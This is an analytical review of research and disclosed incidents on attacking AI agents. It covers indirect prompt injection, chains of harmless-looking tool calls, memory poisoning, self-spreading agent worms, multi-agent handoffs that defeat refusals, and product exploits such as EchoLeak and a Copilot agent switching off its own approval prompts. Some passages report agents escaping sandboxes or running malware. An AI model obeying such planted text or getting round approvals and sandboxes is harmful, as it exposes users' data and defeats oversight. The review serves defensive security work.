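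The study's other headline figure, 80.3%, is the mean success rate per attempt for the version with the separate script, and covers only the second stage. Success rates for the first stage, installation, ranged from 46.2% in Claude Code with review to 100% in Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. If the stages are independent, the whole attack would succeed in about 35% of attempts on Claude Code with review (0.462 × 0.765). The paper's text and table give different values for two of the rates behind the 80.3% average, which matches the table.

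**Persistent goals and scheduled tasks.** Text can gain authority through saved goals and scheduled prompts as well as through subagents. Some harnesses let an agent save a goal, which the harness sends back as a user message until the agent finishes. Some let it schedule a prompt for later. He et al. tested goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and all four routes reached all 13 objectives. Only the scheduled tasks in Codex and Qwen Code faced automatic review, so the results for Codex goals and Claude Code scheduled tasks do not show that a reviewer would have allowed the actions.

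These experiments show that model benchmarks can miss a weakness in the harness. Opus 4.8 resisted 99.5% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, yet an attacker who used Claude Code's delegation feature succeeded in nearly a third of attempts against the same model. The tasks and attacks differed, so these results don't show that the harness caused the whole gap. But a benchmark that always leaves hostile text in tool results cannot detect a harness that later presents that text as the user's words. INFUSE found that commercial harnesses blocked many attacks that worked in a simpler one, so a harness can prevent some attacks and make others possible.

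### Sequences of harmless-looking tool calls

Unsafe composition is harder to test, because the experimenter has to show that the harm comes from the sequence and not from one bad step. The starting point for this work is *STAC* (2025), a study of sequential tool attack chaining that uses a language model to invent chains of two to six tool calls, at least a third of them with four or more. Every call except the last must look harmless by itself, but the combined effect must be clearly harmful. The model judges whether a call looks harmless by whether a helpful assistant would refuse it as a separate request.

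*ChainWatch* reports that these attacks succeed over 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent's earlier tool calls prepare everything the attacker needs before the last call.

The exception for the last call makes this weaker evidence of unsafe composition. Suppose the office assistant finds a contract, copies it to a new folder and then makes the folder public. The first two steps look ordinary, but a careful check of the third step alone might stop it. Spera's two-capability counterexample has no suspicious last step. The 90% figure is for a model from 2025, so it may not hold for current ones.

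*AgentLAB* (2026) builds on this method with four components. A planner divides a malicious task into tool calls that look harmless, and a verifier checks that the sequence works in the test environment. An attacker then writes a prompt for each call and revises it when progress stalls, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded.

In one of its cases, the user asks the agent to read a web page, and the attacker wants to change who belongs to a Slack workspace, a group chat used by companies. The page tells the agent that it needs two codes from a colleague's inbox. A message in that inbox sends the agent to the attacker's website, which shows a false error and presents the Slack changes as the solution. Each step gives the agent a reason to take the next, so it never sees the whole plan at once.

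This case combines unsafe composition with indirect prompt injection. The sequence would not have started if the agent had ignored the first web page. The case therefore shows how one failure can lead to another, but it cannot show how much danger would remain without prompt injection.

*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026) defines a chain more strictly. A run counts as a chain only if it contains at least two tool calls in order and a later call depends on the result of an earlier one. The benchmark tests agents that use chemistry tools to search the literature, propose substances, predict their properties and assess how to make them. Each tool has legitimate uses, but together they could help someone produce something dangerous.

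Even this rule does not show whether the agent would have helped if the attacker had stated the goal openly. A more complete experiment would give the same agent each step alone, the openly harmful request, and the full chain. If the agent accepted the individual steps, refused the open request, and completed the chain, the sequence would be the likely cause of the failure.

### Permissions, session length and attackers who adapt

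Agents in experiments rarely have the same permissions as a real employee. INFUSE runs in containers with restricted network access, and six of the nine configurations in *When Context Gets Root* let the agent run any command without review. Such tests measure whether an agent will carry out a harmful action when the software allows it. In an office, the company's access rules might block the same action, or the agent's credentials might give it access to far more than a test container holds.

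Most of the tests are also short. In Gray Swan's competition, the agent had one turn to respond, so the attacker could not build up a deception over several exchanges. INFUSE has longer tasks, and models that usually took more steps were compromised more often (r ≈ 0.50). But for any one model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack. The correlation may therefore come from other differences between the models, so it does not show that longer sessions are themselves more dangerous. Separate experiments on memory examine what happens when hostile text carries over into a later session.

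INFUSE uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas participants in the competition could watch how a model responded and try again. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants could also reuse attacks that worked. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, in which participants told the agent that it was in a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

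A benchmark made mostly from attacks on weak models can make a strong model look safer against a skilled attacker than it is. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

Automated attackers can search for new weaknesses, but a model trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections, tried it in a replica of the competition and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker whose methods it has never encountered.

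## Experiments on memory and on agents that trust each other

Tests of state poisoning and transitive trust need to run longer than most prompt injection tests, because the harm appears in a later session or in a different agent. Researchers plant hostile text once and then, without intervening again, record what later sessions or other agents do.

### How hostile text becomes a memory

An attack through memory has four steps. The agent reads the text, some of it enters a store, a later session retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. Once the agent has read the text, the chance of success in a particular later session is

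P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved if written) × P(acted on if retrieved).

If each of these were 80%, the attack would succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text enters an agent's long-term memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow standing instructions to save anything useful, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The harness may also condense a long conversation into a stored summary. Only the explicit request requires the attacker to write something that looks like a command. In one example, a document states that re-entering a password at a certain web address is standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi, and the agent saves this as network policy.

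Stored notes reach the agent's context in two ways, and some products combine them. In searched memory, the harness or the agent looks for entries that match the current request, so a false note about invoices returns when the employee asks about invoices. In always-loaded memory, the note is in the context from the start of every session, whatever the task.

### Memory that returns when a request matches it

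In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested how much a match matters. Their attacker controls a document that the user gives to an assistant, but cannot see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. The attacker tries to plant a false memory about the user, for example that she always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. A language model refined a reusable piece of text that could carry many different false memories.

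The researchers tried this on six models. When the model itself decided what to save, it stored false preferences and beliefs in between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of cases. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. The harness also affected these rates, and GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in harnesses modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

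In a second stage, the researchers mixed false memories with harmless ones and started new conversations, half on related subjects. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The table gives the range across the six models for memories meant to change actions.

| Later request | False memory retrieved | Acted on if retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the memory | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

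A relevant false memory looks like useful background, and the agent can apply it while still doing what the user asked. Irrelevant false memories rarely appear and are easy to ignore.

The second stage gave every model a similar number of false memories, including models that had rarely saved any. For Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the three rates for related requests gives about 4% (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 3.0% to 66.0% across the models. Most of that spread comes from how often the models saved false memories, since they differed far less in what they did with a memory once they had it.

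### Memory loaded into every session

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents with different memory designs. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes puts a snapshot of its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of each session. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could only supply content for the agent to read, and did not know which model the agent used or what it remembered.

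The benchmark has 3,240 test cases. After the first session, a judge model checked whether the store contained the attacker's directive. A second session then included a related request, and the judge checked whether the directive had influenced the response. The last column below shows the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across attack types.

| Agent | Written to memory | Influenced the next session if written | Both |
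|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (searched) | 34.3% | 17.4% | about 5% |
| Hermes (always loaded) | 66.7% | 64.7% | about 43% |

Loading explains only part of the difference. Hermes also saves more freely, storing false facts that contained no instruction in 64.5% of cases, compared with 8.3% for OpenClaw. It also condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, and an attacker could make a claim seem important enough to keep by repeating it in several places. Such attacks reached Hermes's memory 85.2% of the time.

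The middle column is better evidence about loading because it counts only memories each agent had already stored. Dash and colleagues attribute Hermes's high rate there to the snapshot, which needs no search. However, they tested only one model, and for email, Slack and web tasks they gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block instead of having it fetch the text with a tool. They also ran only one follow-up session, so the results cannot show how long the influence lasts.

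### How long a planted memory lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted memories across up to 60 sessions. It joins tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into sequences, with a fresh context for each task and one memory store for the whole sequence. The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The text is meant to make the agent do something such as transfer $10 to the attacker's account or recommend a particular hotel.

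The experiment compared five open-source memory systems, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. With simple attack texts, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks. The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the texts using a description of each memory system and the results of trial runs in a separate environment, so this attacker knew more than the one in Dash and colleagues' tests. The table shows results for the rewritten texts when all the tasks came from one area, such as banking.

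| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on if retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

The memory systems stop the attack at different points. Mem0 extracts short facts from each session and often drops the hostile text before storing it. Graphiti keeps the whole session but returns only facts extracted from it. In one run the researchers inspected, the hostile text was in the store word for word, but none of the returned facts contained it. A-MEM searches notes that can preserve much of the original session. Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the full record of the session where the attack occurred, so a search that matches only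 harmless facts can still return the hostile text.

With A-MEM, the agent followed the optimised text in 19.4% of the sessions where it first read the text, and in 44.0% of later tasks. A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the danger. The optimisation selected texts for their later effect, so other attacks may not show this gap.

When the agent acted on a false memory, the memory system could store a record of that action, creating another copy that looked like a precedent. With A-MEM and the improved texts, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one of these later copies. An employee who deleted the original note might therefore leave these copies behind.

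In longer sequences that mixed tasks from all four areas, the attack weakened over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the attack affected about 15% of tasks both in the first ten sessions afterward and more than 30 sessions later. Letta combines memory that it searches with a small core that it loads every time, and Yang and colleagues link the lasting effect to that core.

The result reversed when the store held about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. Letta retrieved the hostile text in only 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and never acted on it. The existing memories may have kept the new text out of the core. The other four systems still failed, though in no more than 5.3% of tasks. Even at these low rates, the attacker succeeded against Memora at least once in 45.2% of the sequences.

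Always-loaded memory can therefore preserve an attack for a long time, but an attacker has to get the text into it first. This is easier in tests that start with an empty store than in an assistant in regular use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern that MINJA, a 2025 attack with a reported write rate above 95%, was tested largely in idealised or controlled settings.

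### Why a request refused from a stranger may succeed from a peer

An agent often has less reason to suspect a task from another agent than the same task found in a document. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that multi-agent systems usually have a coordinator whose instructions subagents carry out without checking them independently. The harness may also label those instructions as a user's message, as in *When Context Gets Root*, and the subagent may never see the strange document that prompted them.

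Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, used three routes to send 18 models the same request to run disguised malware. In the first, a user made the request directly. In the second, the request was in hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent retrieved the document and passed the command to another, whose only job was to run commands.

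| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused to run malware when the request came from a document, and Llama 4 refused when it came from either a document or a user. All three ran the malware when the request came from another agent.

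These percentages are shares of models, not of attempts. Each model faced six versions of the request, with up to three runs of each, and counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once. A model that failed once in 18 runs therefore counts the same as one that failed every time. The difference between the routes also depends on only three models, all from 2025 or earlier.

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they isolated the effect of trust between agents by keeping the agents' internal structure the same. But besides changing the sender, the third route gave the receiving agent a narrower job and showed it the bare command without the text the attacker had written to justify it. The experiment shows that dividing work between agents can defeat a refusal, but it doesn't show that models trust other agents more than they trust people.

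A refusal by one agent may not stop the others either. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) reports several cases in which a group of agents ran harmful code after one member had refused. In one case, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. A file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

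### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-copying prompt tells an agent to do something and pass the same instructions on. Two works from 2024 established the idea. Morris II used such prompts to spread between email assistants, and Prompt Infection spread them through messages between agents in a group. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that both relied on particular applications and hand-built attacks, and neither persisted from one session to the next. The paper describes a later worm that overcomes these limits by spreading through stored files between different agent frameworks, without anyone having to click or approve anything.

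In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined state poisoning with transitive trust on OpenClaw. An infected agent in a shared chat persuades another to add instructions to a settings file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. One instruction makes the agent run the attacker's task at start-up, and another makes it pass the instructions on to other agents it meets. The attacker needs only the access of an ordinary chat participant, though some versions of the attack also require a web page or a published add-on.

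The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network. They infected the first agent themselves, and it had up to three attempts to persuade a second agent, each up to eight turns long. A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and included the instructions in a later message. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. In a separate test of 90 infections, the instructions were still in the settings file after five restarts in all 90 cases.

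The infected agent could send a link to a web page, recommend an add-on "skill", or type out the instructions. The researchers also measured how far each version spread along a chain of up to five agents.

| What the infected agent sends | Success, all five models | Mean length of chain | Success at each step of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Recommendation of a skill | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
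| The instructions themselves | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

The last two columns are not comparable with the first, because the chain tests appear to have used the study's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, which was also the most compliant. In those tests, links and skills spread furthest because each agent received an identical file. Typed instructions changed as each model rewrote them, so an order from a "coordinator" could become a suggestion from a peer, which the next agent was less likely to follow. The rewriting removed authority that the attacker had invented, whereas provenance loss usually helps an attacker by making text seem more trustworthy.

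Some agents spread the attacker's instructions without carrying out the attacker's task. Kimi K2.5 carried out the task in 48% of trials and passed the instructions on in 55%. A safeguard that blocks only the harmful command can therefore leave an agent that appears uncompromised but still spreads the instructions to other agents.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tests a worm that uses a language model to find and exploit flaws in other computers, then installs a copy of its own program on them. Because the worm doesn't need to persuade another agent to follow a message, better handling of untrusted text would not stop it.

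### When a contaminated message keeps spreading

Whether a self-copying prompt spreads depends on how many agents each infected agent reaches and how likely each of them is to adopt the instructions and pass them on. If a contaminated message reaches three office assistants and each has a 0.4 probability of doing so, the mean number of new cases is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the probability is 0.3, the mean is 0.9.

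| Mean new cases per infected agent | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The number of new cases in each round tends to grow if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average, and to shrink until the spread dies out if that mean is below 1. Chance matters when few assistants are infected. With a mean of 1.2, a spread that starts from one assistant still has about a 56% chance of dying out by itself. With a mean of 0.9, it always dies out, but only after infecting ten assistants on average, including the first.

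A company can lower the mean by limiting contact between assistants as well as by making each one harder to fool. If each message reached two assistants instead of three, a probability of 0.4 would give a mean of 0.8. The calculation assumes that every message reaches only uninfected assistants, so real growth would slow as fewer of them remained.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They take the success rates from their experiment and assume that each infected agent meets five others per round. This gives a mean of 4.2 new infections per infected agent for MiniMax-M2.5 (5 × 0.84) and 2.0 for Kimi K2.5 (5 × 0.40). With two contacts instead of five, the mean for Kimi K2.5 would be 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. But the 40% rate counts only cases where an agent both carries out the attacker's task and passes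 the instructions on, and an outbreak can spread without the task being carried out. Using the 55% rate for passing the instructions on, two contacts give a mean of 1.1, which is enough for the outbreak to continue.

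## Attacks demonstrated on products in use

A successful attack on a finished product shows that the failures can still combine after a company has tried to prevent them with injection filters, approval prompts and limits on outgoing links. Published attacks can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would succeed, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

### The promptware kill chain

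Security specialists often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages at which a defender might stop the attacker. Brodt and colleagues built a seven-stage chain for attacks that work through a model's input. They call these attacks "promptware" because the attacks have come to resemble malware. They used the chain to analyse 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below counts the entries in their case-by-case table.

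| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | The model does something it would normally refuse to do | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The hostile prompt finds out what the agent can read and do | 1 |
| Persistence | The hostile text survives beyond one exchange | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send the agent new instructions | 2 |
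| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

Attackers can skip or merge stages, and Brodt and colleagues intend the chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification. The stages describe how far an attacker got, so different failure patterns can lead to the same stage. For example, an attacker can achieve persistence through a poisoned memory that the agent loads every time, or through an email that sits in a mailbox until the assistant searches for it.

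Command and control is rare because it needs both persistence and an agent that fetches material from the internet. In October 2024, a researcher planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it keep checking a public GitHub page for new commands. Other attackers who wanted lasting control used a prompt only to run code, then installed ordinary malware.

Brodt and colleagues give inconsistent totals for attacks that pass through four or more stages. Their abstract gives at least 21, their introduction gives at least 15, and their table lists 22. The introduction may leave out 2024, since 15 of the attacks in the table date from 2025 or January 2026 and the other seven from 2024. Almost every case includes initial access, jailbreaking and a final action, so reaching a fourth stage usually means that the attack also persisted or spread, and all 22 did at least one of the two.

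The paper also argues that attacks have grown steadily longer. The table gives some support for this:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Share | Mean number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% | 4.0 |

Most of the rise happened between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. The later increase is small. If two more of the 2024 attacks had reached a fourth stage, that year's share would have been 75%, higher than the next period's. The Morris II worm reached five stages in March 2024, and no later case went further.

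The choice of cases could also produce a rise in the number of stages. Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" and "popular", and an attack may become prominent because it is elaborate. In 2023, a web page that made a chatbot leak a conversation was news. By 2025, a researcher probably needed a more impressive attack to get the same attention, so simple attacks from that year may be missing from the collection. Some of the added stages also reflect features that companies had added to their products, since an attack cannot persist in an assistant that has no memory or spread from one that has no outside connections.

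The size of the increase depends on how the attacks are counted. In nine cases, the persistent text sat in something like a mailbox or a shared document. If that is not counted as a stage, the share of attacks with four or more stages rises from 42% in 2024 to 57% in the later period. If only attacks on named products are counted, not those on general types such as "email assistants", the share rises from 44% to 78%. The share rises either way, but recounting cannot correct for how cases entered the collection.

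### Red teams at Microsoft and Zenity

Microsoft's red team is a useful comparison because its job is to attack products, so its findings don't depend on which attacks became famous. The team's June 2026 report on a year of work on deployed agents describes text from outside sources as the most reliable entry point. The team often combined this with memory poisoning. One successful injection was then enough, because the agent carried the planted instruction into later sessions.

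For many of its most damaging attacks, the team first had to learn something about the agent's design, such as its tools or approval rules. Often it could do this just by asking the agent. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing in a chatbot, but it is more serious in an agent because the attacker learns which actions are available and how to avoid triggering a check.

This seems to conflict with the kill chain table, where only one case in 36 includes reconnaissance, but the difference is largely one of definition. Brodt and colleagues count reconnaissance only when the hostile prompt carries it out after entering the agent. The table therefore leaves out the work of a researcher who studies a product for weeks and then writes an attack to fit it. Microsoft's experience suggests that leaked design details matter, though a defender who relied on the table might conclude that they hardly do.

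Planting misleading data early in a session and escalating in small steps both worked well. Detecting either required examining the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. The team also regularly got past human approval, in some cases with attack chains that needed no human action after someone started the agent.

Microsoft's announcement describes the frequency of these failures in words such as "high" and "very high" and gives no counts. It therefore supports the claim that injection and memory poisoning occur together in real products, but readers can't use it to estimate how often this happens or to make comparisons with another company's products.

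At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on five products that let an agent operate a web browser. Most of the attacks used text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, an invitation sent to Perplexity's Comet browser took over a whole computer in about five seconds. The attack worked because Comet could write to files on the computer, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed.

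Some other attacks show how an agent's combined access can defeat a safeguard designed for people. Anthropic's Claude extension could log in to accounts protected by one-time codes by waiting for the code to arrive in the user's email. The code is supposed to prove that the account's owner is present, but anyone who controls an agent with access to the mailbox can supply it. In another demonstration, OpenAI's Atlas browser ordered something cheap from Amazon and then persuaded Amazon's shopping agent to swap it for a games console.

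Google's Chrome with Gemini resisted the attacks best. The researchers could not access local files, and they got the agent to open a malicious address only by supplying it in pieces for Gemini to join. But they also got Gemini to delete cloud servers. Google was the only one of the five makers to fix everything Zenity reported. The others said they could not reproduce some flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before.

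### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using her mail, files and messages. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could steal information from it by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

| Step | Pattern | Missing or inadequate check |
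|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an email with instructions that appear to be meant for the employee. | Indirect prompt injection | Microsoft had an injection filter, but it judged the wording, which the attacker could change. |
| The employee later asks Copilot about her work. Copilot's search finds the email and places it alongside internal documents. | Provenance loss | No rule kept outside mail apart from confidential material. |
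| Copilot follows the email and picks out sensitive information. | Confused deputy | Copilot checked what the employee could read, but not what the sender could. |
| Copilot puts the information into the address of an image in its answer. | Unsafe composition | A filter removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. |
| The browser loads the image through a Microsoft service that the page trusts, and the service passes the request to the attacker. | Transitive trust | The page checked the address of the trusted service, but not where the service would send the request. |

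In this attack, the researchers got through a different gap in each of three safeguards: the injection filter, the link filter and the browser's list of trusted addresses. Anyone with time to test one layer after another could do the same.

Microsoft could have stopped the theft without recognising the email as hostile by banning the automatic loading of images from addresses the model had written. To stop the email from influencing Copilot's answer, Microsoft would also have had to keep it out of the context or limit what its author could influence. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as a persistent attack because the email stayed in the mailbox until a search retrieved it. The attack didn't need to alter Copilot's memory, so deleting the email before the search would have prevented it.

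Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers. A later chain against Copilot, CVE-2026-24299, again used displayed content to get data out. According to the security company Adversa AI, this chain added memory poisoning, which gave the attacker a lasting way back in, and a delayed tool call. Brodt and colleagues explain that in a delayed call, the hostile text tells the agent to act only after the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". A harness that forbids new actions immediately after the agent reads outside text may then treat the action as a response to the user.

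### A coding agent that could change its own settings

The GitHub Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773, disclosed in August 2025, let an attacker run commands on a programmer's computer. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has published many attacks on agents, was among those who reported it.

Copilot could edit a project's files without the user's approval, but it normally needed approval to run a command. One of the files it could edit held the code editor's settings for that project, including one that turned off the approval prompts.

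The attack began with indirect prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues list source code, a GitHub issue and a web page as possible locations for the hostile text. The text led Copilot to change the setting, after which Copilot could run the attacker's commands with the programmer's rights, making it a confused deputy. The attack also involved unsafe composition, because editing a file and running a command were both ordinary actions for Copilot but together removed the requirement for approval. The changed setting remained in the file and could affect later sessions, so the attack was also an example of state poisoning.

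Copilot had no rule requiring the programmer's approval before it changed a file that controls its own permissions. With that rule, the hostile text could still have led Copilot to attempt the change, but the programmer would have seen a request to turn off her own safeguards. Better resistance to injection would also have helped, but only against text that the model detected as hostile. Unlike the theft of the contract by email, this attack gave the agent a new permission, which is what most programmers mean by privilege escalation. Microsoft released a fix in the same month that the attack was disclosed.

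Other coding agents have since had the same weakness. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, in which hidden text on a web page made the agent rewrite its list of MCP servers. Kiro then started a server the attacker controlled. Amazon fixed the flaw in July 2026, almost a year after the Copilot case. Two flaws in the Cursor editor allowed injected instructions to make the agent overwrite the program meant to confine it.

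The same digest describes an index of seven escapes from the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. The agent usually escaped by writing a file where it was allowed to, which a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. Hardy's compiler damaged the billing records in a similar way. A designer who lets an agent write files therefore needs to know which other programs will act on those files.

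### Approved commands and published output

Coding agents also run unattended, for example to review changes that strangers propose to a public project. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this role. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an attack in which a proposed change comes with a tidy bug report. The agent takes commands from the report, gets them approved because they look safe, runs them, and posts the output publicly. Anthropic's system disclosed secrets this way.

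Meged says of approving the commands and publishing their output that "neither decision is wrong alone". The hostile report delivered the attack, but he places the flaw in the harness, which approved the commands without checking where their output would go. A check that connected the two decisions would have had to determine whether the output could contain a secret and whether strangers would see it.

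Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported and paid him a reward, but he found another route after each fix. He says the fixes were careful, but each one showed him where the new limit was. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without writing a file, leaving a log entry or connecting to an outside server, so checks for those signs had nothing to detect.

The other two companies' agents failed at different points. When the agent in Google's Gemini CLI ran a command, the software did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured. Google rated the problem's severity 10 out of 10 in its advisory. OpenAI's Codex CLI has a sandbox that protects a list of file locations. When several stages of a job share a workspace, one stage can write something that the next accepts as trusted context, which combines state poisoning with provenance loss.

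Novee builds automated systems for this kind of attack, so it has an interest in showing that harnesses are weak. The rewards and Google's advisory provide some independent confirmation that the flaws were real. They don't confirm Meged's broader view that vendors who fix one attack route at a time leave the underlying exposure in place, although his repeated success against the same system does support it.

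### Protocol pivoting between agents

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin described attacks that pass from one agent to another, which he calls "protocol pivoting". *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a Russian news report whose title means "AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP", says that he demonstrated them on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. The attacks have three main steps:

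1. An agent finds a malicious instruction in something it reads and treats it as part of its work. This is indirect prompt injection, and the agent needed a way to tell whether the instruction came from someone entitled to give it.
2. The agent sends the instruction to another agent as an ordinary task. The second agent accepts it because it came from inside the organisation, although it might have refused the same request from an outsider. This is transitive trust, made possible by provenance loss. A record of the original source, checked on arrival, would have revealed the outsider.
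3. In some versions, a server then sends a request to an internal system that the attacker cannot reach. The server is a confused deputy, and it should have checked the destination.

The last step is server-side request forgery, which has been known in web security for years. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, had a flaw of this kind. It could follow a redirect to an address inside the private network without properly checking the destination. The flaw scored 8 out of 10 for severity, and Google fixed it by restricting which addresses the software may contact. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored only 2.7 and was fixed in September. The difference in scores suggests that "protocol pivoting" covers problems that vary widely in severity.

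Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that these attacks are essentially a form of prompt injection. He has a point about how they begin, since the first agent would have had nothing to pass on if it had ignored the planted instruction. Lupinacci and colleagues had already tested the handover between agents in 2025, so that step is not new either.

Google's repair is the best argument for looking beyond prompt injection. It limited where a piece of software could send requests, which helps whether a request began with an attacker, a confused agent or a programmer's mistake. It did not make any model better at recognising hostile text. A company that treated the case as prompt injection might retrain the model or add filters and leave the redirect flaw in place. Vervier's description fits the start of the chain well, but each later step has its own repair, so a new name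 for the whole chain explains little that the individual steps don't.

### Four studies from July 2026

Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (20 July 2026) that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within about ten days, and argued that all four attacks exploited the same underlying flaw. According to Vedomosti's Russian summary of the article, *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), the proposed common factor is the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. This explanation fits some of the four studies better than others.

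**A forged click.** Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome start a task by faking a click. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a program, but Claude for Chrome did not check. An extension with access to the Claude website could therefore start any of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. According to The Hacker News (2026), in the default mode the user still has to approve before Claude reads the email. TechRadar gives the severity as 7.7 out of 10 by default and 9.6 when the user has allowed Claude to act without asking.

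The attacker also needs the user to have installed a malicious extension, and OffSeq notes that the attacker can only choose among the nine tasks, not write new instructions. The model carries out a genuine task for someone who had no right to start it. This is a confused deputy without prompt injection, much like Hardy's compiler, so keeping untrusted content away from the model would not have prevented the attack. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, an earlier Anthropic patch had limited what another extension could request but not who could make the request. Manifold said the attack still worked on 7 July, several weeks after it reported the problem to Anthropic.

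**A false memory.** Another study used an email to plant false instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they could influence later work. MemGhost, an attack published on 6 July, matches this description. Callahan reports in *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* that a single email succeeded 87.5% of the time. This is the closest match to the trifecta's second part, since the agent has to read untrusted content. But the trifecta alone does not explain why the instructions last, which depends on state poisoning. An agent with a false memory can also do damage later without sending any data out.

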